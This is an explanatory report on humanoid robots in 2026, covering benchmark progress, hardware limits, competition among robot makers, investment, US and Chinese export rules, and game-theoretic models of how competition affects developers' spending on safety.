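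Table tennis is a partial exception because the robot has to respond to a moving ball, but the table is always the same size and the ball bounces in much the same way. Laundry is less predictable because every shirt in a basket lies in a different heap, and simulators are poor at cloth. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) proposes laundry as the real test, and it was the task that every model failed in Artificial Analysis' trial. A firefighting trial in Beijing in August was closer to paid work than a sprint is, and few of the 23 teams finished it.

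Developers can help a robot cope with its surroundings by putting random obstacles into the simulation where it trains, but this only prepares it for situations they have thought of. Fauna Robotics trained a robot that could walk on almost every surface, but it tripped on a textured, high-friction carpet, so the company bought a lot of carpets.

### Touch, wear and reliability

The best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, according to the Hindustan Times, but they sense much less. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch or notice small differences in temperature. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says robot hands cannot match that sensitivity. Better sensors alone would not be enough, because programmers would also have to work out how a robot should use the data.

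The importance of touch is less clear than it seemed a few years ago. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* set humanoids a series of chores that he expected to be beyond them. He included putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter because he thought they would require a sense of force. Within months, Physical Intelligence did both using cameras alone, with a model that learned each task from hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. He now thinks he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers can do. However, hundreds of demonstrations per task are a lot to collect, and small mistakes matter little when spreading peanut butter. The broken dishes in Artificial Analysis' experiment suggest that judging force may still matter when a mistake can't be undone.

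Robots also have to be durable, which more training data won't solve. Doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, particularly in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Wires that bend repeatedly eventually break, so Reflex, the Brooklyn company with the wheeled humanoid, wants its wiring to survive at least 20 million bends. At 10,000 movements a day and one bend per movement, the wiring would last about five and a half years. Small faults can also take a long time to appear. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position.

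Even a working robot may not save labour. A forum discussion, *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, quotes an article by Samuel Greengard about Japanese care facilities that tried robots for several weeks. Staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients, their workload rose, and they typically stopped using the robots within days. Benchmark success rates don't include the time people spend setting up and rescuing the robot.

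### Will progress speed up or stall?

Playground argues that robot progress has sped up, using an index that combines many robot benchmarks. Every 400 points by which one model is rated above another multiplies its odds of outscoring the other on the same benchmark by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points above π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model, so its odds of outscoring π0 are roughly 100 to 1. The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Playground calculates that if the faster pace continues for another year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the older pace.

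The faster line is open to doubt because it covers only three months, and two language models released eight days apart account for 281 of the points. Dedicated robot models are still following the slower trend. Playground also sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in them. The index rates models against each other, so a model can beat π0 at odds of 100 to 1 and still fail at nine in ten of the hardest tasks.

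The models have also improved in absolute terms. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground suspects that AI labs have begun training their general models specifically to control robots, because Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict. If that is right, the labs may already have made the easiest gains, or they may have barely started.

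Some people expect the software to set off a second acceleration, in manufacturing. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics lab Pantograph, thinks a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for the compounding growth that might follow as robots build more robots. But the starting point is low, and a stock of 90,000 humanoids would have to double 15 times to reach about 3 billion, which is still fewer than the world's workers. That would take 15 years if the stock doubled annually, and less than four if it doubled every three months. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million shipments by 2030 implies that annual shipments will double about every 13 months. For production to grow much faster than that, robots would have to help make the motors, batteries and chips as well as assemble other robots.

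Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT and the best-known sceptic, expects touch, reliability and hardware to hold robots back. He also told Greengard that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". That claim now looks wrong, because language models hold the top two places in Playground's index. Precision tasks, where a sceptic would expect the least progress, saw none in the year to August, but the leader's odds on them then rose 21-fold. The dishwasher and laundry results, the 16 unfinished workflows and the care homes do fit his view that touch, reliability and hardware will hold robots back. Anyone who expects robots to match people within a year or two has to explain how those problems will disappear so quickly.

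Younger researchers disagree about the same question. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen at Princeton doubts it for much the same reasons as Guanya Shi, and adds that Astra reacts poorly to sudden changes. *Robot-Use Agents*, an MIT essay, describes delay and unreliability as real limits that engineers will probably overcome.

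The evidence best fits a forecast of quick progress on tasks a robot can practise and repeat, and much slower progress on whole jobs in places nobody has prepared. If Playground's faster trend holds, safety researchers would have about a year before robots could do most of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. If Brooks is right about hardware, they would have considerably longer before robots could do most physical jobs.

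Robots may be working near people soon, because companies can deploy them before the software is ready. Tau Robotics already charges customers $60 an hour to bring a humanoid into their homes to clean, and a remote operator can take over when the robot gets stuck. Slow manufacturing also offers less protection than it seems to, because a company can send a better AI model to robots it has already sold. Machines bought this year for entertainment or research could become much more capable without anyone building new ones.

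## Who is competing, and what do they gain by being early?

Some competitors sell the AI model, some sell the robot it runs on, and a few sell both. The company that sells a robot therefore often doesn't write the software that could later make it more useful. The benefit of being early depends partly on what a company sells.

### Models, bodies and complete robots

The American companies Physical Intelligence, Skild and Generalist develop models meant to run on other companies' robots. So does Google DeepMind, whose closest partner is Apptronik, the Texas maker of the Apollo humanoid. Google and Mercedes-Benz, an Apptronik customer, both invested in the $520 million funding round that Apptronik (2026) announced in February. The Chinese model developers X Square, Galaxea and Spirit AI are each worth roughly $3 billion, according to a Reuters report in Arab News.

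Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). The best-known Chinese makers are Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech.

Tesla, Figure and 1X develop both the robot's body and the AI model that controls it. Humanoid, a younger London company, does too, although it has hired Bosch to manufacture its robots. OpenAI will join them if it builds the humanoid robot that Altman has promised to demonstrate in 2027.

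These groups are starting to overlap. UBTech recently advertised for a chief scientist to lead its AI work, offering up to 124 million yuan (about $18 million) in pay and shares, and Unitree has about 30 researchers working on models that predict how objects behave. Nvidia sells chips and simulation software to almost every competitor, owns a stake in Figure, and in November helped fund the German robot maker Agile Robots. Its revenue grows as its customers buy more computing, whichever of them wins.

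### What a fleet of 10,000 robots would collect

According to the Hindustan Times, the unnamed head of a Californian robotics company estimates that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains new videos. If that were true, the first company to put 10,000 robots to work might be very hard to catch up with.

The comparison with YouTube isn't quite right. YouTube has long said that its users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or 30,000 hours every hour. Ten thousand robots recording nonstop would produce only 10,000 hours of video in that time. If each robot had four cameras and each camera's video were counted separately, the total would be 40,000 hours, but the hourly average would fall to about 26,700 if the robots worked 16 hours a day.

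Most of YouTube is useless for training robots, though, so existing robot training data are a better comparison. If each robot ran for 16 hours a day, the fleet would record 160,000 hours daily. Robbyant, the robotics unit of the Chinese company Ant Group, trained a model on the same number of hours in total, of which only 50,000 were recordings of robots guided by humans. At 100 usable hours a day, the data centre in Wuhan would need more than four years to produce what the fleet would record in one day.

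Many of those hours would be nearly identical, because a robot that moves brackets from a bin to a tray all year mostly records the same movement. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up that collects data from human cleaners wearing sensors, cleans a customer's home free for the first three hours and charges from $10 an hour for later visits. It presumably learns much less from those later visits. Even if only 1% of the fleet's recordings contained anything new, that would still be 1,600 hours a day, or 16 times Wuhan's output. But if robots need billions of hours, as the vice president at Micro1 guessed, the fleet would take 17 years to record the first billion.

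How long a lead in data lasts depends on how fast the robot fleets grow. Suppose two companies run fleets of the same constant size, and one starts a year before the other. After two years the leader has twice as much data as the follower, but after five years it has only 25% more. If both fleets double every year, the follower stays at about half the leader's total. The relative gap widens only if better data bring the leader more customers, whose robots then send back more data. ServerNews' *Figure AI потратит $3,5 млрд на аренду у Nscale ИИ-мощностей* describes Figure's strategy as such a loop.

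Yet Figure also collects data without needing customers. Its Index project gathers videos of people doing various jobs, and the company says it produces 35 minutes of training data every second, according to Infobae's *Figure y Nscale invierten 3.500 millones de dólares en 100.000 GPUs NVIDIA* (2026). That is 50,400 hours a day, as much as about 3,150 robots would record in 16-hour shifts. By April, Figure had built only 350 of its current robot model. An hour of human video is less useful than an hour of robot data, but a newcomer could collect it as easily as Figure does.

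Tesla plans to build a fleet of Optimus robots before it has customers for them. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in October that Optimus has no equivalent of the millions of Tesla cars that send back driving data. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, the company will instead have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. If this works, a late entrant with enough money could buy much of an early entrant's data advantage.

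AgiBot had built more than 20,000 humanoids by the end of September, according to Global Times' *China's robotics startup AgiBot completes new round of funding* (2026). Even so, Reuters found no clear leader among the Chinese companies collecting training data. One likely reason is that few of this year's humanoids do ordinary jobs, and a robot that dances at a shopping centre records little that would help it stack shelves.

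Data from one robot can also help train another. Robbyant trained its software on data from 20 robot configurations across 17 brands, so a developer can learn from robots without selling its own. A robot maker might not need robot data at all if it can rent a general-purpose model that already controls robots well. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the company had tried GPT-6 on its robots with encouraging results.

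Even a failure that a remote operator has to fix produces training data. A company that believes the first large fleet will win therefore has a motive to put unfinished robots near people, which matters for safety. The evidence so far suggests that the company would gain less from deploying early than it expects.

### Investors pay for demonstrations and orders

Money is a more immediate reason to hurry. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to the research firm ITjuzi, cited in Arab News. City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too Expensive for Investors* reports a total of 109.2 billion yuan from another firm, iiMedia Research. ITjuzi counted 322 deals and iiMedia 172, so they must define the industry differently. By either count, investment was far larger than sales. AgiBot,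 which says it earned more than any other general-purpose robotics company in those six months, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan.

Because these companies have so little revenue, investors have to judge them by what their robots visibly do and what customers promise to buy. Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion in February 2024 to $39 billion in September 2025, according to SmartAsset's *Figure AI IPO* (2026). The company doesn't publish detailed accounts, but it has shown its robots at work, including in an 11-month trial loading sheet metal for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina.

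In September 2026, Figure agreed to rent $3.5 billion of computing from Nscale, which is more than the roughly $2.3 billion Figure has raised in total, according to ServerNews. The first chips are due in the second half of 2027. Figure will need to raise or earn much more money, and new investors will want to see progress. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is in talks to invest another $1 billion in Figure, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics*. Some of that money could return to Nvidia through Nscale.

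Orders also help companies raise money. In May, Humanoid signed a binding agreement to supply the German manufacturer Schaeffler with 1,000 to 2,000 wheeled robots by 2032. Two months later, it raised $152 million from investors including Schaeffler, at a valuation of $1.35 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).

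Apptronik said its February funding would "accelerate time to market". Howard Morgan, whose firm led the round, expects $1 billion of orders starting in 2027, at around $80,000 per robot per year, according to PYMNTS's *Apptronik Raises $520 Million to Roll Out Humanoid Robot* (2026). If each order covered one year of work, that would be 12,500 robots. Morgan thinks $80,000 is cheap for a machine that can work three or four shifts, including weekends, but the cost would be much higher if the robot needed a person to watch it.

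Unitree's stock market listing in Shanghai on 19 August showed how large the rewards could be. Shares sold at 150.8 yuan opened at 1,100. Unitree raised about 6.1 billion yuan at the lower price, so the jump mostly benefited the people who had bought at that price. It also exaggerated demand, because only 7.44% of the company's shares were available to trade, according to Global Times' *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (2026). Still, it gave other companies an idea of what investors might pay, and Global Times' *Why did Unitree lose 100 billion yuan in market value* (2026) reports that more than 20 other embodied AI companies planned to list.

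Outlook Business' *Unitree IPO Stokes Fear That China's Humanoid Robot Boom Is A Bubble* (2026) cites reports that China's securities regulator has informally raised its listing requirements for humanoid makers and wants to see recurring revenue, shrinking losses or significant technological innovation. The stricter requirements may keep weak companies off the stock market, but they also give companies waiting to list a reason to sell robots sooner.

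### The million robots in Musk's pay plan

Musk has a personal incentive to deliver robots. Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), a presentation filed with the US securities regulator before shareholders voted on Musk's pay, lists "1M Bots Delivered" as one of 12 operational milestones. Three others are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software and a million robotaxis in commercial operation. The remaining eight are earnings targets.

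The award has 12 equal parts. To earn each one, Musk generally has to reach a new target for Tesla's market value and one more operational milestone. The first part requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one of the 12 milestones, so he could earn it by selling cars, without delivering a robot. But he needs the million robots to earn the whole award. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, calculated that the full award was worth about $141.5 billion on the day Tesla granted it. Each part is about 1% of the company, or roughly $20 billion at a market value of $2 trillion.

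Musk's Tesla pay plan rewards volume more than speed. He has about a decade to meet the targets, according to EVwire's *Roundup everything you need to know about Tesla shareholder meeting*, and gets nothing extra for beating Figure or Unitree. None of the 12 milestones concerns safety. Musk's public timeline is much shorter than the plan's. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports a goal of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. At that rate, Tesla would build a million in less than a year.

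Tesla's spending probably creates more pressure than the pay plan does. It stopped making two of its car models and gave their production line in California to Optimus. It expected capital spending of more than $25 billion in 2026, up from about $8.5 billion the year before, though that also covers robotaxis and other projects. Tesla reported a 43% fall in quarterly profit, to $787 million, on the same day as the start of Optimus production, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The first robots are going to the Academy, and Tesla doesn't plan to deliver any to other companies until the end of 2027, so shareholders will be funding a product with no sales until then.

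### Cheaper robots and the search for profit

Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. Dermot McGrath, a technology consultant in Shanghai, told Reuters that robot makers had concluded "the margin won't come from the hardware but from the brain". If dozens of companies sell similar bodies, customers can choose the cheapest. An AI model that learns new jobs is harder to copy, and its developer can keep charging for improvements after selling the robot.

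Unitree's accounts complicate this explanation. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 44% in 2022 to about 60% in 2025, even as prices fell. The bank Nomura notes that Unitree makes its own motors and gears, and that parts from outside suppliers account for only 14% to 18% of costs. The margin covers the whole company, including its robot dogs, but if it held for humanoids, the average one sold in 2025 would have brought in about 100,000 yuan more than it cost to make. The average price may also have fallen partly because the mix of models changed, since Unitree launched four series of humanoids in just over two years.

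Gross margin leaves out research costs, though, and competition over software raises those costs. In the first half of 2026, Unitree's revenue rose by 49%, but its profit excluding one-off items fell by 19%, according to Global Times' *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan* (2026). A smaller maker that buys its motors from suppliers has less room to cut prices and more reason to look for profit elsewhere.

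Price competition among robot body makers can therefore lead some of them to compete on AI models too. They may not profit from this, because they will face specialists such as Physical Intelligence and AI labs such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a customer might prefer to run one of those companies' models on a cheap body.

### Governments push and restrict the industry

China's government has encouraged humanoid robot makers but worries that there are too many. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, warned that more than 150 companies were making very similar robots. It feared they would flood the market and squeeze out real research, as Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reports. More than half of the companies were start-ups or had come from other industries, according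 to BusinessGhana's *A humanoid robot shaped bubble is forming*.

At the same briefing, the agency promised faster research into core technologies, more facilities for training and testing, and clearer arrangements for companies to enter and leave the market. It did not tell companies to slow down. The government then made faster humanoid development part of its national plan for 2026–2030. A company that expects the government to reduce the number of competitors has good reason to grow before that happens, which may be why the warning didn't discourage investment. A state-backed AI fund has reportedly become a shareholder in AgiBot.

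On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve most wireless devices before they go on sale in the country, stopped authorising new foreign-made mobile robots. The rule covers humanoids, robot dogs and many robot vacuum cleaners. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) says the government cited an incident in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes.

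The rule directly favours companies that were early. Models that the FCC authorised before 28 July can stay on sale, and their makers can keep sending certain software updates until at least January 2029, according to *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mintz. A Chinese company whose robot was not ready until August needs special approval from the Department of War, even if its robot is better. Other companies may conclude that they should get products authorised before the rules change.

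The rule can also apply to American companies' robots, because it depends on where a robot and its parts come from. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and US components must account for more than 65% of the cost of its parts, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026). Many makers would struggle to meet that threshold. Morgan Stanley estimated that a humanoid's set of actuators, the motorised units that move its joints, cost about $22,000 in 2025 from China and an average of $58,000 from elsewhere, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026). If a robot's parts cost $50,000, including $22,000 for Chinese actuators, US components would make up only 56% of the cost even if every other part was made in the United States. Tesla uses many Chinese components in Optimus.

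In October, President Trump declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. He has not imposed tariffs but has ordered talks with trading partners, and officials must report on the talks by late April 2027.

China announced its own restrictions on 30 November. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots, including those that weigh at least 80 kilograms with batteries or can move at 20 kilometres an hour. Reports differ on how many humanoids this covers. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times describes controls on some of the most advanced humanoids, but Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) says two-legged robots are excluded from one category unless they can be assembled into a controlled system. UBTech expects no direct effect on its business, but Unitree's shares fell as much as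 9.2% on the news.

The controls also apply to powerful joints and to software designed for any legged robot, including systems for collecting data and training models. Foreign makers could lose access to some Chinese technology that would have helped them catch up. Chinese developers face a similar problem with American chips. Zhu Mingxuan, who leads AI development for the Aether robot at the Chinese company JoyIn, expects the shortage of advanced chips to become serious as robots grow more capable.

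These measures make the contest between companies look more like one between countries. They may also weaken the common argument that a domestic company must hurry or lose its home market to a foreign rival. An American company that spends six more months on testing has less to fear from a new Chinese model, at least in the United States.

### Does the first mover win?

Being early has helped some companies. Figure's trial at BMW led to more work, and its newer robot now handles parts at the same plant. A factory that has fitted its shelves, safety procedures and staff training around one robot has reason to keep that supplier. Unitree sold thousands of humanoids while many competitors were still building prototypes, and it raised money before the regulator became more cautious.

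But Boston Dynamics, a famous pioneer of humanoid robots, didn't profit from being first. Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, points out that it has worked on humanoids for more than a decade without large-scale sales, and has changed owners several times (Global Times, *Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization*, 2026). AgiBot was founded only in February 2023, yet it shipped 43% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count.

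Newcomers can also catch up quickly on hardware. In April 2026 a robot from Honor, a smartphone company, won Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to PBS NewsHour's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The previous year's winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Running is a poor test of useful work, but Honor took the first three places even though other robot makers had put a lot of effort into running.

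The same has happened with software. OpenAI spent years away from robotics, yet its general model overtook specialised robot models on some benchmarks, and the time away may have helped. Training also gets cheaper for those who wait. Nvidia says its Rubin chips can train one common kind of AI model with a quarter as many processors as the previous generation needed. A follower can buy the newer chips without having paid for the older ones.

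An early company also has to survive until customers want what it sells. In Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026), Pan says a real boom could come next year or a decade from now, because humanoids still struggle to outperform industrial robots in factories and robot vacuums in homes. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Reuters that optimists might be right about when a model will first handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks in demonstrations, but that he "would add years, not months" before customers can rely on it.

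Investors have become more doubtful as well. The STAR50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, lost about 40% of its value between its July peak and the autumn, according to iDNES.cz's *AI euforie v Číně skončila. Některé akcie ztratily polovinu hodnoty*. By 6 November the robot makers Dobot and Geekplus had each fallen about 80% from their peaks. Unitree dropped to 404 yuan in mid-October, then recovered to 657, more than four times its issue price. This autumn's fall in AI shares can't fully explain the robot makers' losses, because Geekplus peaked in January and Unitree began falling the day after it listed.

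Private investors have been less discouraged. UA.News' *Agile Robots raises $500 million at $8.5 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Agile Robots raised $500 million at that valuation on 12 November. This was a week after one of the worst days of the year for American technology shares. AgiBot's latest funding, reported on 1 December, valued it at more than 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion).

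Competition may stay intense even if funding dries up. A fund manager told Reuters that falling prices would stop many companies from listing, which would leave fewer competitors. But a company that had counted on selling shares next year would have to find customers before its cash ran out, and might cut testing short to do so.

The evidence for a lasting first-mover advantage is therefore weaker than one would expect from the companies' hurry. A company that waited six months could lose a funding round, a factory contract or access to a national market, and any of these losses could put a start-up out of business. But the delay probably wouldn't let a rival take over the whole industry. A company with as much money as Google or Tesla could wait much more easily than one that has promised to spend more than it has ever raised.

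## When does competition make developers spend less on safety?

A robot start-up that could miss its next funding round by waiting six months has good reason to release early. It has less reason to release a dangerous robot, because a bad accident could drive away the same investors. For more than a decade, researchers have built mathematical models to work out which pressure is stronger. The answer depends mostly on how close the competitors are, how much a small lead is worth, and who suffers when something goes wrong.

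### Why a close rival makes the leader less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.8, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which in the model is equally bad for every team.

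A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the second-best team is behind the leader by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore just under s − D, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

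s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e.

To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety at or below D/e. Going any lower would only make a disaster more likely, so it chooses exactly D/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8 instead, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.7, and would prefer that to the payoff of 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader would not gain by dropping out either, because the rival's safety level is only 0.1. Both teams would prefer a safer race, but neither can make it safer by being more careful alone.

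Having more teams usually raises the risk of disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions. If capabilities are public, μ is 2 and enmity (e) is 1, the paper's formula gives a 42% risk of disaster with two teams and 67% with five. The risk is higher with five because the best two teams tend to be closer in capability, with an average gap of 0.33 instead of 0.67. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ.

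The risk also depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. With the same numbers and two teams, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. But private knowledge can also be more dangerous than public knowledge. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything.

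### How much a small lead decides

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the best score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave each of two competing states a probability of winning:

P(state 1 wins) = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, a coin toss decides the winner. At m = 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e again, so the older model is an extreme case of this one.

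More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also largely determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Rivals race less hard if they learn that the gap between them is wide, but cut precautions if they learn that it is narrow. In a high-enmity example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

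Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a similar contest to study AI labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay would reduce the total hazard, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, a competing lab would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by at least about 8.3%. Labs that chose a common speed would accept the same delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. A competing lab requires a much larger reduction partly because it counts only its own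 share of the danger, but mostly because the delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize.

In Gan's simulation, racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ, which sets how much being early matters, to make the simulated labs race at that speed, so these numbers aren't forecasts. The effect of changing κ is more informative. If being early matters half as much, the risk falls from 75% to 49%, and if it matters twice as much, it rises to 81%.

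Gan also tested a rule that requires every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The risk fell to 54%, but the labs offset some of the benefit by moving computing power from customers to capability research, which rose from 50% to 75%. A safety requirement that doesn't limit speed can therefore help, but less than it would if the labs didn't react.

The number of competitors also matters in newer models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a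 firm just as hard if it had dropped out, so it might as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner but also makes it safer, because firms can put more into both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only a few labs.

### When does a safety rule help?

Some risks are worth taking, and banning them would do more harm than good. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines which ones. In its model, developers who skip precautions work v times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. Developers copy whichever approach seems more successful.

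In a short race for a very large prize, two careless developers reach the prize v times as fast as two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They therefore do better if v(1 − p) is more than 1, which for v = 1.5 means p must be below 0.33. Han and colleagues call this region the innovation zone because enforcing precautions there would reduce the developers' total gains.

When p is above 0.33, all the developers would be better off if everyone were careful. But a careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful one and splits it with another careless one. Against an even mix of opponents, it wins three quarters of the prize on average, while a careful developer wins a quarter. Carelessness therefore spreads as long as 3v(1 − p) is more than 1, which holds until p reaches 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, a rule requiring care gets developers to do what they would all prefer.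 Above 0.78, careless developers fail so often that carefulness spreads without a rule.

In a long race, the income earned along the way matters more than the final prize. With v at 1.5 and p at 0.6, careful strategies therefore did better in long races, while careless ones took over in short races. One weakness of the basic model is that it measures welfare by the developers' own winnings, so the harm to a passer-by injured by a robot would count only if it also reduced those winnings.

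People don't seem to follow these thresholds closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more. Each unsafe move made the player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying the race. If the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 applied to this game, players should have been much more careful when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%. There was no significant difference, and the players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

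In the two fullest analyses, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make an unsafe move next. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because when both players had just played safe, race position had a statistically significant effect in only one of those analyses. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, and players in a short game don't have lawyers or safety engineers, as companies do. Still, if companies react in the same way, one company's visible shortcut on safety could influence its rivals more than a published estimate of the danger.

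### When buyers, courts and regulators make safety pay

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that the most plausible reason is how much unsafe drugs cost their makers. Buyers avoid products with a bad reputation or pay less for them, people who are hurt can sue, and regulators can impose penalties. These pressures limit how far companies will lower safety to compete. The British technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox similarly cites aviation as an industry in which strict global standards have helped progress (Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

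Adding liability to the 2013 model shows how large the effect could be. In the original, a winner whose AI causes a disaster loses only the prize. Suppose it must also pay damages of 0.5, half the value of a safe win. For the earlier rival, which was 0.1 behind with enmity at 0.5, overtaking a leader with safety s now has an expected payoff of (s − 0.1) − 0.5(1.1 − s), because the rival would pay damages whenever its own AI failed. Giving way still has a payoff of 0.5s. The two are equal when s is 0.65. Because damages make the rival less willing to risk a disaster, the leader can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.65 without losing its place.

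Liability deters a company only if the company expects to pay. If a start-up has $10 million and causes $100 million of harm, the last $90 million can't deter it, since it would already be bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would help, because a careless company would face a higher premium before anyone got hurt.

Buyers can reward safety only if they can judge it, and Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system. Even its developers may not be able to predict how it will fail. Buyers also have less reason to protect strangers than to protect themselves. Askell and colleagues mention a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the people who had chosen the car. Courts and regulators have to give the company a reason to protect pedestrians.

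Askell and colleagues also point out that being first isn't always an advantage, as Boston Dynamics found with humanoids. When it isn't, a company gains little by cutting precautions to save time.

### Do robots fit these models better than AGI?

Robots fit the optimistic case quite well. If a humanoid breaks somebody's wrist, the victim and the machine can be identified, and there is probably a recording. Courts may have to decide whether to blame the company that made the body or the one that supplied the AI model, but someone will be held responsible. The market can also support several successful companies, since one can supply robots to car plants while another supplies them to homes. Developers can earn money from robots each year, so the contest looks more like the long race in which careful developers did better.

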